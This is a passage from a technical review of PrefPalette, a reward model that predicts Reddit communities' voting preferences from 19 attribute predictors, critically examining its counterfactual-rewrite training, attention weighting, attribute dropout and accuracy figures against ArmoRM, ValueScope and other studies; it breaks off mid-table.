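An attribute predictor is a small model that estimates how strongly a text shows one attribute. Li and colleagues chose not to train theirs on real comments rated from 1 to 5 by people or a language model. They give four reasons: raters disagree, the numbers on a scale are ambiguous, some attributes are rare, and attributes in real comments tend to occur together. If most formal comments are also polite, a model trained on them may fail to distinguish formality from politeness.

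They used counterfactual rewrites instead. For each attribute, they took 100 comments from each of 680 subreddits and had Llama 3 405B, a much larger model than ValueScope's, rewrite every comment at five levels of the attribute. This produced 340,000 rewrites per attribute. The five versions of each comment form ten pairs, which gives 680,000 pairs per attribute and almost 13 million for all 19.

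No one has to label these pairs, because the instruction that produced each version also gives its level. A model with about 1 billion parameters then learns to score the version with the higher level above the other. Its loss for each pair is

−log σ(r(higher) − r(lower)),

where r is the predictor's score. This is the same loss as for a reward model, except that the label records which text has more of the attribute, not which one people preferred.

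As with ValueScope's win rates, the labels record only the order of the two comments in a pair, so a pair with levels 1 and 2 counts the same as one with levels 1 and 5. Li and colleagues use σ to convert the score to an intensity between 0 and 1. As in a reward model, training depends only on the differences between scores, so an intensity of 0.5 doesn't mean that a comment is neutral. This matters less than it might, because the main version of PrefPalette uses the predictors' internal representations instead of the intensities.

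The same 19 predictors are used for every community, whereas ValueScope had separate classifiers for each topic. Because the predictors are shared, different communities can be described by their weights on a common set of attributes.

### What 99% accuracy leaves untested

Li and colleagues tested the predictors on pairs they had kept out of training. Accuracy ranged from 98.4% for sarcasm to 99.8% for directness on comments, and from 98.5% for power to 100% for politeness on posts. They conclude that the predictors "can reliably extract latent attribute information from text".

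This conclusion is too strong. The test pairs are rewrites of the same kind as the training pairs, so the results show that the small models can recognize what the large model does when it follows such instructions, but not that people would agree about the levels or that the predictors work on ordinary comments. If the large model tends to signal support with "omg" and exclamation marks, a predictor could do very well on the test by detecting these and still give a low score to a real comment such as "I went through this last year, message me any time."

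ValueScope's results suggest that real comments are harder. Its sarcasm classifiers agreed with people on 67–83% of pairs of real comments, depending on the topic. That test was too different from PrefPalette's to show which system measures sarcasm better, but 98.4% would be a remarkable score for any model on a question that people often disagree about.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly validate the attributes with human annotations. They asked four annotators to compare r/AskHistorians comments on stimulation, security and power, with 100 pairs for each attribute, but used the answers to check the reward model's weights. Comparing the same answers with the predictors' scores would have been a useful test of the predictors.

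### Can a rewrite change one attribute alone?

The method assumes that a rewrite changes the target attribute and nothing else important. If A_k(y) is the intensity of attribute k in text y, and y′ is a rewrite of y meant to change attribute a, then A_k(y′) should be about the same as A_k(y) for every k other than a. Li and colleagues claim that their approach "ensures" this, but report no measurements of it.

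Their published example makes the claim doubtful. The original comment, from r/technicallythetruth, concerns a medical symptom that people rarely discuss. These are the five versions, from least to most supportive:

| Level | How it begins | Words | How it continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "are u kidding me" | 57 | Scolds people for laughing at a serious problem |
| 2 | "come on, we all know this is a joke" | 36 | Complains that people ignore the symptom |
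| 3 | "this is actually a common thing that happens" | 18 | Notes calmly that it can be an issue |
| 4 | "same lol but yeah it's wild" | 24 | Is glad that somebody mentioned it |
| 5 | "omg i'm so glad you brought this up!!" | 49 | Thanks the poster and sympathizes with people who have the symptom |

Supportiveness increases from top to bottom, but politeness and empathy, which are separate attributes in PrefPalette, seem to increase with it. Length varies by a factor of three, but the longest versions are at the two ends, so a predictor couldn't simply learn that longer means more supportive. The middle version is also the calmest and has no slang. One example can't show how common such side effects are, but Li and colleagues chose it to illustrate the method.

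Comparing a text with its rewrite can distort the estimate of how much an attribute affects a reward model's score, because the rewriting model may change other attributes too. Suppose it makes a casual text formal and also corrects the typos, and that formality adds 0.5 to the score while correct spelling adds 1.0. The estimated effect of formality will then be 1.5. *RATE* (2024) addresses this by rewriting the rewrite to make it casual again and comparing the two machine-written versions. Neither has typos, so the difference is 0.5. In the paper's experiments on length, sentiment, complexity and helpfulness, rewriting twice significantly changed the estimated effects.

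ValueScope compares originals with rewrites, so it is exposed to this problem. PrefPalette's predictors are less exposed, because all five versions in a set are machine-written and any change they share cancels out. But changes that grow with the target attribute don't cancel out. If each more supportive version is also more polite, neither comparing the versions nor rewriting twice will separate the two attributes.

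Fully separating some attributes may not make sense. It is hard to imagine a comment becoming much more empathetic without becoming more supportive. Schwartz lists tradition and hedonism among the values that nearly always conflict, so a rewrite that appeals much more strongly to religious custom may have to appeal less to pleasure. His theory is about people's priorities, and a single text can appeal to both values. Still, changing a text's appeal to one value while holding the other nine fixed would often make it sound unnatural.

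How much this matters depends on how the predictors are used. A "supportiveness" predictor that also responds to politeness can work well for predicting votes, but it could mislead when used to explain them, since a community that cares only about politeness might appear to value support. A simple first check would be to run all 19 predictors on the rewrites for each attribute and see which scores change. The predictors may themselves confuse attributes, so people would also need to rate a sample.

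### Where should the list come from?

Even perfect predictors would be of limited use if the attributes were wrong for the community. Three studies of values on Reddit suggest what a fixed list of attributes can miss.

Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, also used Schwartz's ten values, but they trained their classifiers on texts that people had labelled. One classifier detects whether a text is relevant to a value, and the other whether its stance is positive or negative. They checked both on Reddit content. The relevance classifier's rankings had an average correlation of 0.51 with the annotators' rankings, compared with 0.63 between the annotators themselves. The stance classifier reached an F1 score of 0.72, where 1 is the maximum.

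They then applied the classifiers to posts and comments from 11,616 subreddits. r/religion and r/atheism were among the communities where tradition came up most, and both had a negative stance towards it. r/vegan had a very negative stance towards conformity. So whether a community talks about a value doesn't show whether it approves of it, and PrefPalette's single scale may blur the two.

Borenstein and colleagues also point out that a random Reddit post is unlikely to express any Schwartz value. PrefPalette's predictors still score every comment on all ten. For a comment that identifies a fish, the universalism score may reflect little more than chance similarities in wording.

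The values that people express in a forum also don't necessarily match those of the wider population. In subreddits for US states, tradition came up more where surveys found more conservatives (a correlation of 0.55) and more religious people (0.63). But across 32 countries, the average correlation between values on Reddit and in questionnaires was −0.03.

Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, derived their list of values from comments instead of choosing it in advance. They sampled 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022. They gave GPT-4o each comment with the one it replied to, and had it generate up to three keywords for what made the comment worth upvoting. Grouping similar keywords produced 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Two annotators checked 160 of the comments and found that 77% of the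 extracted values were present.

Only humour and relatability appeared in at least three quarters of the subreddits in both years. Conciseness did so only in 2016. Most values appeared in fewer than a quarter. Resilience, for example, appeared in seven subreddits in 2022. PrefPalette's list covers humour and conciseness (as low verbosity), but it has no obvious counterpart for relatability, nostalgia or accuracy.

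The same study also tested an older and much shorter list of attributes, combining measures of supportiveness, agreement and politeness into one "prosociality" score and relating it to votes. Among subreddits with a statistically significant relationship, 76% in 2016 and 82% in 2022 were less likely to highly upvote more prosocial comments. In ValueScope, by contrast, every community preferred supportive comments to toxic ones. The two results could both be true, because ValueScope estimates what would happen if the same comment were more supportive, while Goyal and colleagues compared different comments. A good joke, for example, can win many votes without supporting anybody.

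Their open-ended method has its own weaknesses. GPT-4o was given only successful comments, so we don't know whether humour is more common in them than in unsuccessful ones. Its keywords are also guesses about why people voted. In 135 cases it gave no keyword because it judged that the comment didn't deserve upvotes, most often for offensive language. If a community enjoys cruelty, a model that has learned to avoid endorsing cruelty may not list it as a reason for upvotes.

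Two newer methods avoid the first weakness by looking for what separates preferred from rejected texts. *What's In My Human Feedback* uses sparse autoencoders, neural networks that describe each text by a small number of active features. It also distinguishes the preferences that annotators express from those that a dataset can measure, a distinction that matters when the responses are one-sided. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (2025) relates named concepts to preferences with a regression that separates general effects from domain-specific ones. A similar analysis of subreddits could estimate which attributes matter in all communities and which matter in only a few.

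Researchers can also ask members what their communities value. Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’*, surveyed 2,769 Reddit users about the values of 2,151 subreddits. Goyal and colleagues found that their own list of attributes covered 11 of the 29 subcategories in a taxonomy that Weld, Zhang and Althoff built from survey answers. Much of the rest, such as a community's size or its moderators, isn't visible in a comment, so no list of text attributes could include it.

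A fixed list of attributes makes communities easy to compare, and PrefPalette's method would work with a different list. But omitting one attribute can make another look more important than it is. Li and colleagues note that preferences also depend on things like factual correctness, which none of their 19 attributes measures. If accurate answers in some community tend to be long, a model with a verbosity predictor but no accuracy predictor may mistake a preference for accuracy for a preference for length.

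## Adding the attributes to the reward model

The 19 attribute predictors estimate how formal, funny or traditional a comment is, but not which communities like such comments. In PrefPalette's second stage, Li and colleagues connect the predictors to a reward model and train it on votes.

### From a comment to a score

Suppose somebody on a baking forum asks why their sourdough never rises, and a reply reads, "Have you tried waking it up earlier?"

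A language model first processes the post and the reply together. It turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called a hidden state, which it updates at each layer. PrefPalette uses the final token's hidden state from the last layer as the text encoding, h₀, because only the hidden state at that position can include information from the whole text.

Each predictor then processes the reply and produces its own hidden state (h₁ to h₁₉), which is a list of numbers. A predictor would normally reduce this list to a single attribute score, but PrefPalette uses the whole list. The appendix gives its length as 3,200, which is odd because the predictors are built on Llama 3.2 1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers.

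Next, every attribute gets an attention score:

eᵢ = u·tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂h₀ + c)

W₁ and W₂ are matrices, u and c are lists of numbers, and training on the votes sets all four. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Because the formula includes h₀, the same joke can get a high attention score for humour under a silly post and a low one under a medical question.

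A softmax converts the attention scores to importance weights, which are all positive and add up to 1:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(e₁₉))

If all attributes were equally important, each would have a weight of 1/19, or about 5.3%. The model then averages the predictors' hidden states using these weights, adds the result to the text encoding, and reads off a score:

m = α₁h₁ + … + α₁₉h₁₉

r = w·(h₀ + γm) + b

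The number γ sets how much the attributes count relative to the text encoding. It starts at 0.5, and training adjusts it along with w and b. The loss for each pair of comments is the usual one for reward models, −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

### The same steps with numbers

This invented example reduces the model to three attributes and hidden states of two numbers so that the arithmetic can be done by hand. Let h₀ = (1.5, 0.5), w = (1, −2), b = 0 and γ = 0.5.

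| Attribute | Hidden state hᵢ | Attention score eᵢ | Importance weight αᵢ | w·hᵢ | Contribution to the score, γαᵢ(w·hᵢ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humour | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1 | +0.30 |
| Supportiveness | (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.27 | −2 | −0.27 |
| Formality | (0, −1) | −0.5 | 0.13 | 2 | +0.13 |

The exponentials of the three attention scores are 2.72, 1.22 and 0.61, which add up to 4.55. Dividing each by the total gives the weights. The weighted average of the hidden states is m = (0.60, 0.14). Adding half of m to h₀ gives (1.80, 0.57), and the score is 1.80 − 2 × 0.57 = 0.66.

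The text encoding alone would have scored 0.50, so the attributes added 0.16. Humour has more than twice the weight of supportiveness, but their contributions are nearly the same size and have opposite signs. An importance weight is never negative, so whether an attribute raised or lowered the score depends on the sign of w·hᵢ.

Suppose a second reply, which suggests a warmer kitchen, goes through the same steps and scores −0.34. That is 1.00 below the joke's score, so the model predicts the forum will prefer the joke 73% of the time.

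The second reply has its own hidden states, so it also has its own importance weights. This lets PrefPalette represent a community that likes moderately formal replies best, which it couldn't do with a fixed weight for formality.

### Attribute dropout

Scoring a reply this way means running the text encoder and then 19 more language models of about a billion parameters each. To avoid this cost after training, Li and colleagues remove the attributes at random during training, more and more often as it goes on. At training step s out of a total of S, the probability of removing them is

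p = min(0.8, s / 0.75S).

When the attributes are removed, the score is w·h₀ + b. In a run of 100,000 steps, the probability p of removing them is 0.4 at step 30,000, reaches 0.8 at step 60,000, and stays there. Averaged over the run, the attributes are removed 56% of the time. The paper uses λ for p in the main text, but for γ in one of the appendix's formulas.

The text encoder is meant to "internalize" the patterns that the predictors supply, and it might, but nothing in the loss specifically rewards this. When the attributes are missing, the training step is the same as for an ordinary reward model, and the text encoder could learn to predict votes without them. Training the text encoder to predict the attribute scores as a second task would be more direct. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists attribute-level scores among the extra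 training signals that researchers have tried for Bradley–Terry reward models.

Li and colleagues don't report whether the model keeps its accuracy when the predictors are switched off. They also don't state which mode produced their main results, but the predictors were probably on. In an experiment with different sets of attributes, they write that they grouped the attributes "during training and evaluation", and the version with all 19 has the same average accuracy as the main result, 84.9%. A version trained with no attributes reached 83.7%. Accuracy with the predictors off might fall between these two figures, but that is a guess. It would be easy to test by running the trained model with m set to zero.

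The mode that skips the predictors also has no importance weights, because the formula for eᵢ uses the predictors' hidden states. A developer who wanted to explain a deployed model's scores would have to run the predictors.

### Where the group enters

Li and colleagues present the model as learning how different communities weight the attributes, but none of these formulas contains a variable for the community. The score depends only on the post and the reply. The model could learn each community's weights if Li and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each community, or trained one model for all of them with the community's name in the input, as Kumar and colleagues did in ComPO, but the paper describes neither approach.

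The best indirect evidence for separate models is that ValueScope trained a separate vote predictor for each subreddit. PrefPalette uses ValueScope as a baseline and follows its data processing. Without attributes, PrefPalette has the same average accuracy as that baseline, which suggests that PrefPalette is the baseline with attributes added. If so, its text encoder probably also receives the comment's time, as ValueScope's predictor does. Separate models would also explain why PrefPalette tested 45 communities when it had data for 680, since testing them all with one shared model would have taken little extra compute.

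The length of training suggests instead that one model was trained on all the communities. Li and colleagues report three passes over the data, up to 100,000 pairs from each community, and 128 pairs per step. That makes about 2,300 steps for a single community and about 105,000 for all 45 together, which is close to the reported 100,000. However, the appendix gives 10,000 pairs per community, so the figures can't all describe the same setup. Separate models still seem somewhat more likely overall, but the published description doesn't settle the question.

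If all communities share one model and the community's name appears only in the text encoder's input, the name can change the importance weights but not w or the hidden states that the predictors compute from the reply. A given reply's tradition term, γαᵢ(w·hᵢ), would then have the same sign in r/religion as in r/atheism, and only its size could differ. If one of these communities liked an appeal to tradition and the other disliked it, the text encoding would have to account for the difference. With separate models, each community has its own w, so the term's sign can also differ.

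It also affects what happens with a new community:

| Design | What a new community needs | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A separate model for each community | Enough votes of its own to train a model | The attribute predictors are reusable, but nothing carries over about how to weight them |
| One model with the community's name in the input | Votes, so that training can give the name a meaning | An unfamiliar name tells the model little |
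| One model without the name | Nothing | Two communities with the same post and reply always get the same score |

The third design would infer the community from the post, so it would work best for a new forum that resembles an old one.

PrefPalette cannot take a fixed set of attribute weights for a community as input. Its importance weights are the output of a network with millions of parameters, and averaging them over a community's comments describes the model's behaviour but gives nothing that can be fed back into the model. If each community were instead described by 19 fixed numbers, attributes should in principle make a new community easier to add, because a developer could estimate the numbers from a modest number of votes, or moderators could propose them.

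### Appending the scores as text

Li and colleagues also built a simpler version, PrefPalette-Score. It turns each predictor's hidden state into a score and appends the scores to the reply. The reward model then reads them as part of the text, roughly as if the joke about sourdough ended with "humour 0.9, formality 0.2". (The paper doesn't give the exact format.)

This design needs no attention formula, and people can read and change its inputs. For example, lowering the humour score from 0.9 to 0.1 while leaving the reply unchanged would show how the reward model responds to that score. But there are no importance weights to inspect, and because the reply is still in the input, the model can ignore the scores and infer the humour from the reply.

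PrefPalette-Score is 0.9 points less accurate than PrefPalette on average. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the flexible weighting of hidden states. But PrefPalette combines hidden states by attention, while PrefPalette-Score puts scores in the text, so the versions differ in format as well as weighting. Language models don't always handle strings of decimals well, so some of the gap may come from the format. Applying the attention formula to the 19 scores would separate the two explanations.

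### Explicit ratings mixed by context

Several earlier reward models learn to predict separate, human-readable ratings for properties such as correctness and verbosity, and then combine them. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) calls these multi-objective reward models. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, learns only which response somebody chose.

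The reward model most similar to PrefPalette is ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 8B and described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). Both models happen to have 19 dimensions, but the lists are very different. ArmoRM's dimensions come from rating scales in existing datasets and include helpfulness, honesty, safety, verbosity and five aspects of computer code, but not humour, sarcasm or Schwartz values.

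Wang and colleagues started with a language model that had already been trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model, and kept it fixed. On top of it they fitted a linear layer that predicts all 19 ratings from the final hidden state:

minimize the average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²

They rescaled every rating to lie between 0 and 1, and skipped any that a dataset didn't include. They argue for using ratings because pairs don't record how far apart two responses are, which is also a limitation of PrefPalette's predictors. However, somebody has to supply the ratings, and their meaning depends on who did. Helpfulness appears twice among the 19 because human annotators rated it in one dataset and GPT-4 rated it in another, using different instructions.

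A second network, called the gate, reads the encoding of the prompt and produces 19 weights. As in PrefPalette, a softmax makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. The score is

r = g₁(x)q₁ + … + g₁₉(x)q₁₉,

where gₖ(x) is the weight of rating k for prompt x, and qₖ is the response's rating after a correction for length. Wang and colleagues wanted safety to count heavily when a prompt invites a dangerous answer and much less when it asks for help with mathematics. They trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, so ArmoRM learns its ratings from ratings and its weights from choices.

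The correction for length is necessary because most of the ratings rise with verbosity. Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others, choosing the multiple so that the corrected rating has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. Suppose two answers have helpfulness ratings of 0.80 and 0.70 and verbosity ratings of 0.90 and 0.40, and the multiple is 0.3. The corrected helpfulness ratings are 0.53 and 0.58, so the shorter answer now has the higher rating. This correction is simple because the ratings are explicit. PrefPalette has a verbosity predictor, but subtracting verbosity from its other 18 hidden states would be harder.

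On RewardBench, a standard test at the time, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it started from. This shows that a reward model can produce readable ratings without losing accuracy. We can't tell whether the ratings caused the gain, because ArmoRM also learned from additional data, including many pairs about mathematical reasoning. The evaluation also didn't include a version with fixed weights, so the gate's contribution is unknown.

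ArmoRM differs from PrefPalette in what its weights depend on. The gate reads only the prompt, so two responses to the same prompt get the same weights, and the gap between their scores is

g₁(x)(q₁ − q₁′) + … + g₁₉(x)(q₁₉ − q₁₉′).

This is the weighted sum again, with weights that change from prompt to prompt. Each term shows how much one rating favoured one response over the other. But the formula can't represent a taste for moderate formality, because a rating's weight is the same for every candidate response to a prompt. It also can't penalize a property directly, since no weight is negative. This matters for length, but hardly for ratings such as honesty and correctness, which nearly everybody wants to be high. It would also matter for sarcasm or tradition, which some groups like and others dislike. A model like ArmoRM would need to allow negative weights for such attributes, or have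 a separate rating for each end of the scale.

ArmoRM also has no input for the group, so its gate learns to weight the ratings the same way for every group. Because the ratings are explicit, researchers can replace the gate with their own weights. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) mixes pairs of ArmoRM's ratings, such as honesty and safety, in chosen proportions to create artificial preferences. It then trains a small language model on these preferences and tests the model on five of ArmoRM's ratings, three of which were not used in training. The same approach could represent a group if researchers knew that group's weights.

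### What hidden states keep, and what they cost

| | PrefPalette | PrefPalette-Score | ArmoRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute information | 19 hidden states | 19 scores, written into the text | 19 predicted ratings |
| Source of that information | Machine-written rewrites | Machine-written rewrites | Ratings by people and language models |
| Weights depend on | Post and reply | No explicit weights | Prompt only |
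| Can people edit the attribute values? | Not in a meaningful way | Yes | Yes |

A gentle pun and a cruel joke might both score 0.8 for humour, and a reward model that received only this number would have to treat them alike. The predictor's hidden state contains a couple of thousand numbers or more, so it may still distinguish them, and the reward model can then learn that a community likes one and dislikes the other. Likewise, a comment that defends a religious custom and one that mocks it could get similar scores for tradition but have quite different hidden states.

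The label "humour" describes what Li and colleagues trained the predictor to detect, but it doesn't limit what the reward model takes from the predictor's hidden state. The predictor began as a general language model and reads the whole reply, so its hidden state probably also reflects the reply's length, topic and wording. If long replies are popular in some community, the "humour" channel could help to predict votes even if humour contributed nothing. To check for this, researchers could train predictors on meaningless labels and replace the real predictors with them. If accuracy and the pattern of weights stayed much the same, those results wouldn't depend on what the attributes mean.

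The importance weights also can't be used directly to predict the score without an attribute, because they have to add up to 1, so removing one attribute raises the weights of the others. In the example with three attributes, the score was 0.66, and supportiveness contributed −0.27. If supportiveness is removed before the softmax, humour's weight rises from 0.60 to 0.82 and formality's from 0.13 to 0.18. The score becomes 1.09, compared with 0.93 if only supportiveness's contribution is subtracted.

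Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, found a much larger problem of this kind inside ordinary reward models. A reward model's score is a linear function of its final hidden state, and each layer adds to that state, so the score can be split exactly into one contribution per component. Nadaf did this for ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, using about 695 preference pairs for each. He then swapped each component's activity between the preferred and the rejected response and measured how much the score changed. The components' contributions were a poor guide to their causal effects, with an average rank correlation between the two of −0.03 for ArmoRM and −0.26 for Skywork.

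These components sit deep inside the network, where later layers can compensate for a change or amplify it. PrefPalette adds its attributes after the last layer, so the contributions in the table above are exact as long as the weights stay fixed. Nadaf's result applies more to the text encoder and the 19 predictors, which come before that point. The same is true of ArmoRM, where people can read the 19 ratings and their weights but not how the network arrived at a 0.7 for honesty. In PrefPalette, people can read only the weights.

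## How much the attributes improve prediction

Using attributes raises PrefPalette's accuracy by about one percentage point on average, but requires running 19 extra language models to score a comment. PrefPalette's lead over GPT-4o is far larger, though nearly all of it comes from training on the communities' votes.

### The test on 45 communities

Li and colleagues trained their models on Reddit data from 2022 and held out 3% of the posts for testing. They chose 45 of their 680 subreddits at random. The models had to pick which of two comments had more net votes, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

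The paper compares PrefPalette with four other systems. GPT-4o worked from a prompt, with no training on votes. Dialog-RPT, with about a billion parameters, is a standard Bradley–Terry reward model that reads the post and the comment. ValueScope, as used here, is the same kind of model with information about time added. PrefPalette-Score adds the attribute scores as text.

| Community | GPT-4o | Dialog-RPT | ValueScope | PrefPalette-Score | PrefPalette |
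| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r/unpopularopinion | 56.4% | 65.9% | 69.0% | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| r/NoStupidQuestions | 61.3% | 63.2% | 68.7% | 68.7% | 69.4% |
| r/AskHistorians | 66.8% | 89.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% | 91.6% |
| r/explainlikeimfive | 62.4% | 76.3% | 79.6% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| r/AskOuija | 53.4% | 89.0% | 90.3% | 90.4% | 90.6% |
| r/ProgrammerHumor | 55.6% | 68.0% | 74.0% | 74.8% | 75.7% |
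| r/confession | 59.1% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 90.5% | 91.8% |
| Average of all 45 | 57.9% | 80.9% | 83.7% | 84.0% | 84.9% |

PrefPalette came first in all seven communities the paper lists. Li and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds, and the averages varied by only about 0.2 to 0.4 points. The improvement over ValueScope is therefore probably real on this data, though small.

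The PrefPalette paper also states that the gains are largest in communities with well-established norms, citing r/AskHistorians and r/confession. These two have the highest accuracy, but Dialog-RPT already reached 89–90% there without any attributes. PrefPalette's gain over ValueScope was 1.1 points in r/AskHistorians and 1.4 in r/confession, compared with 1.7 in r/ProgrammerHumor. The gain was only 0.3 points in r/AskOuija, where members spell out joke answers by posting one letter at a time, and a single letter has very little style to measure.

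### Where the 46.6% comes from

The paper's abstract reports that PrefPalette outperforms GPT-4o by 46.6%. This is a relative figure: 84.9 is 1.466 times 57.9. The difference is 27.0 percentage points, which the intermediate systems let us split up:

| Change | Average accuracy | Points added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without training | 57.9% | |
| Train a small reward model on the votes | 80.9% | 23.0 |
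| Add information about time | 83.7% | 2.8 |
| Add the 19 attributes | 84.9% | 1.2 |

So the attributes account for about 4% of the lead over GPT-4o. In 1,000 pairs, they reduce the number of mistakes from 163 to 151. (The paper gives this gain as 1.4%, which is again relative.)

GPT-4o predicted r/confession's preferences from general knowledge alone, while the other models learned from thousands of that community's votes. Reasoning first didn't help. GPT-4o scored 57.8% when it wrote out its reasoning, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 56.3%. A fairer comparison would have fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same votes, or at least shown it some examples.

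GPT-4o is also an old model. There seems to be no published replication of PrefPalette's results, and no test of 2026 models on the same pairs. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that, on other data, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human preference labels 68–70.5% of the time. They agreed with one another about 82% of the time, so they seem to share preferences that differ from people's.

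Newer models also favour particular ratings when they act as judges. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) describes a test on 120 management articles, split evenly across four quality tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put almost all of them in the second tier, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 mostly used the middle two.

The most relevant comparison is in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a large Stanford-led study of how well models predict real-world judgments. The researchers asked Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, to judge directly whether posts on two subreddits had been popular. On r/Jokes, Gemma ranked a popular joke above an unpopular one 72% of the time, nearly as often as a smaller model trained on the votes (75%). On r/WritingPrompts, where people write short stories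 in response to a prompt, Gemma was right only 61% of the time, compared with 79% for the trained model.

Gemma may have done well on jokes partly because the popular ones appeared many times in its training data. But a current model would probably beat GPT-4o's 57.9% in some communities and still score far below a trained model in others.

### Which attributes help

Li and colleagues also trained versions of PrefPalette with only some of the attributes. They report six communities, shown here with the percentage points that each set of attributes added:

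| Community | Accuracy without attributes | Gain from the 9 norms | Gain from the 10 values | Gain from all 19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r/humor | 87.3% | +4.5 | +1.3 | +4.1 |
| r/TooAfraidToAsk | 70.8% | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.2 |
| r/unpopularopinion | 69.0% | +1.2 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| r/Conservative | 74.5% | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| r/destiny2 | 71.2% | +2.1 | +2.3 | +1.7 |
| r/KitchenConfidential | 77.4% | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
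| Average of all 45 | 83.7% | +0.8 | +0.7 | +1.2 |

On average, the norms alone add 0.8 points, the values alone add 0.7, and all 19 attributes together add 1.2, so the two lists' contributions overlap somewhat.

r/humor provides the best evidence that it matters what the attributes measure. The norms, which include humour and sarcasm, added 4.5 points there, while Schwartz's values added 1.3. The other communities are harder to interpret. In r/Conservative, either list gave the same 0.9 points, and adding the second list gave nothing more. In r/destiny2, a forum about a video game, values such as tradition and benevolence helped slightly more than the norms did. Those values might matter to the players. But adding nine or ten more language models might help a little whatever their labels.

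Using all 19 attributes was less accurate than using the norms alone in r/humor (by 0.4 points), and less accurate than using either list alone in r/destiny2 (by 0.4 and 0.6). This may be because the importance weights have to add up to 1, so predictors that are useless in a community can take weight away from useful ones. It could also be chance. Li and colleagues don't give the number of test pairs, but 3% of the 10,000 to 100,000 pairs they mention for each community would be 300 to 3,000. An accuracy of about 72% would then have a standard error of 0.8 to 2.6 points. Versions tested on the same pairs can be compared more precisely, but a difference of half a point in one community is still weak evidence. The average over 45 communities is much more reliable.

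### The drop in January 2023

Li and colleagues then tested the models on data from January 2023, just after the training period.

| Model | 2022 test | January 2023 test | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialog-RPT | 80.9% | 56.2% | 24.7 |
| ValueScope | 83.7% | 68.0% | 15.7 |
| PrefPalette-Score | 84.0% | 68.0% | 16.0 |
| PrefPalette | 84.9% | 69.3% | 15.6 |

PrefPalette still led ValueScope by 1.3 points. The two models lost almost exactly the same amount of accuracy, which does little to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the attributes make the model more robust to change over time. The three models that lost less accuracy than Dialog-RPT differ from it in using information about time, and Li and colleagues themselves suggest this explanation in their discussion of the results.

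Posting time helps prediction because early comments have a head start. A model given the posting time can use this pattern in any month, whatever the comment is about. The pattern is real and can be very strong, but it reflects how many people saw a comment more than what they like. On r/WritingPrompts, Spangher and colleagues used only timing and position in the thread to predict which stories were popular, and their predictions were better than those of a model trained on the stories' text. In the January test, PrefPalette beat Dialog-RPT by 13.1 points, but ValueScope, which has no attributes, beat Dialog-RPT by 11.8.

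Dialog-RPT's drop of 25 points within a month, nearly to chance, is strange. Spangher and colleagues trained a model on r/Jokes posts up to 2018 and tested it on jokes from 2019 and 2020. It ranked popular jokes above unpopular ones 74% of the time, compared with 78% for a model trained on all years. If tastes in humour changed that little in two years, a change of taste is unlikely to explain Dialog-RPT's drop.

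The two test sets probably differ in some other way. Held-out posts from 2022 share news stories, running jokes and regular authors with the training posts, which would make them easier than new posts. The archive might also have recorded January's votes after a shorter delay, which would make those votes noisier. The paper doesn't investigate the cause. If shared content is the main reason, 69.3% is a better guide to how PrefPalette would perform in use than 84.9%, since a deployed model always scores new comments.

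### Why ComPO's figures aren't comparable

The reward models in the ComPO study reached 64–66% accuracy when they were given the community's name. PrefPalette scored 19 points higher, but the two studies built their pairs differently, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

The filters in ComPRed, the dataset behind ComPO, stop a model from scoring well by favouring early comments and leave it little to gain from favouring long ones. PrefPalette states only that one comment in each of its pairs received more votes than the other. A model can still use both timing and length on these pairs, which probably makes them easier to predict. But they also include near-ties, such as 5 votes to 4, which are harder to predict and which ComPRed leaves out. The two studies also used different subreddits and different base models.

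Training PrefPalette on ComPRed with and without the attributes would be more informative. The earlier comment never wins in ComPRed, so an improvement from adding the attributes would be better evidence that they capture taste.

It would also help to know what baseline the 1.2-point improvement is measured against. If Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each community, which seems somewhat more likely, the version without attributes already had all the information a community identifier provides.

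### How much of a taste can criteria capture?

PrefPalette's accuracy is weak evidence of how well its 19 attributes describe a community's taste, because the model also reads the whole text. Testing this would require predicting votes from named properties alone. Spangher and colleagues did this, but with their own criteria instead of PrefPalette's attributes.

They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, journalism, fiction and humour, along with real-world judgments of them, and built 42 prediction tasks from this data. Some labels are decisions by gatekeepers, such as whether a conference accepted a paper. Others are selections by experts, such as prizes, or community votes, such as upvotes and citations.

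For each task, they compared three kinds of model:

| Model | What it receives |
| --- | --- |
| Verifiable | Measurements by computer programs, such as paragraph structure |
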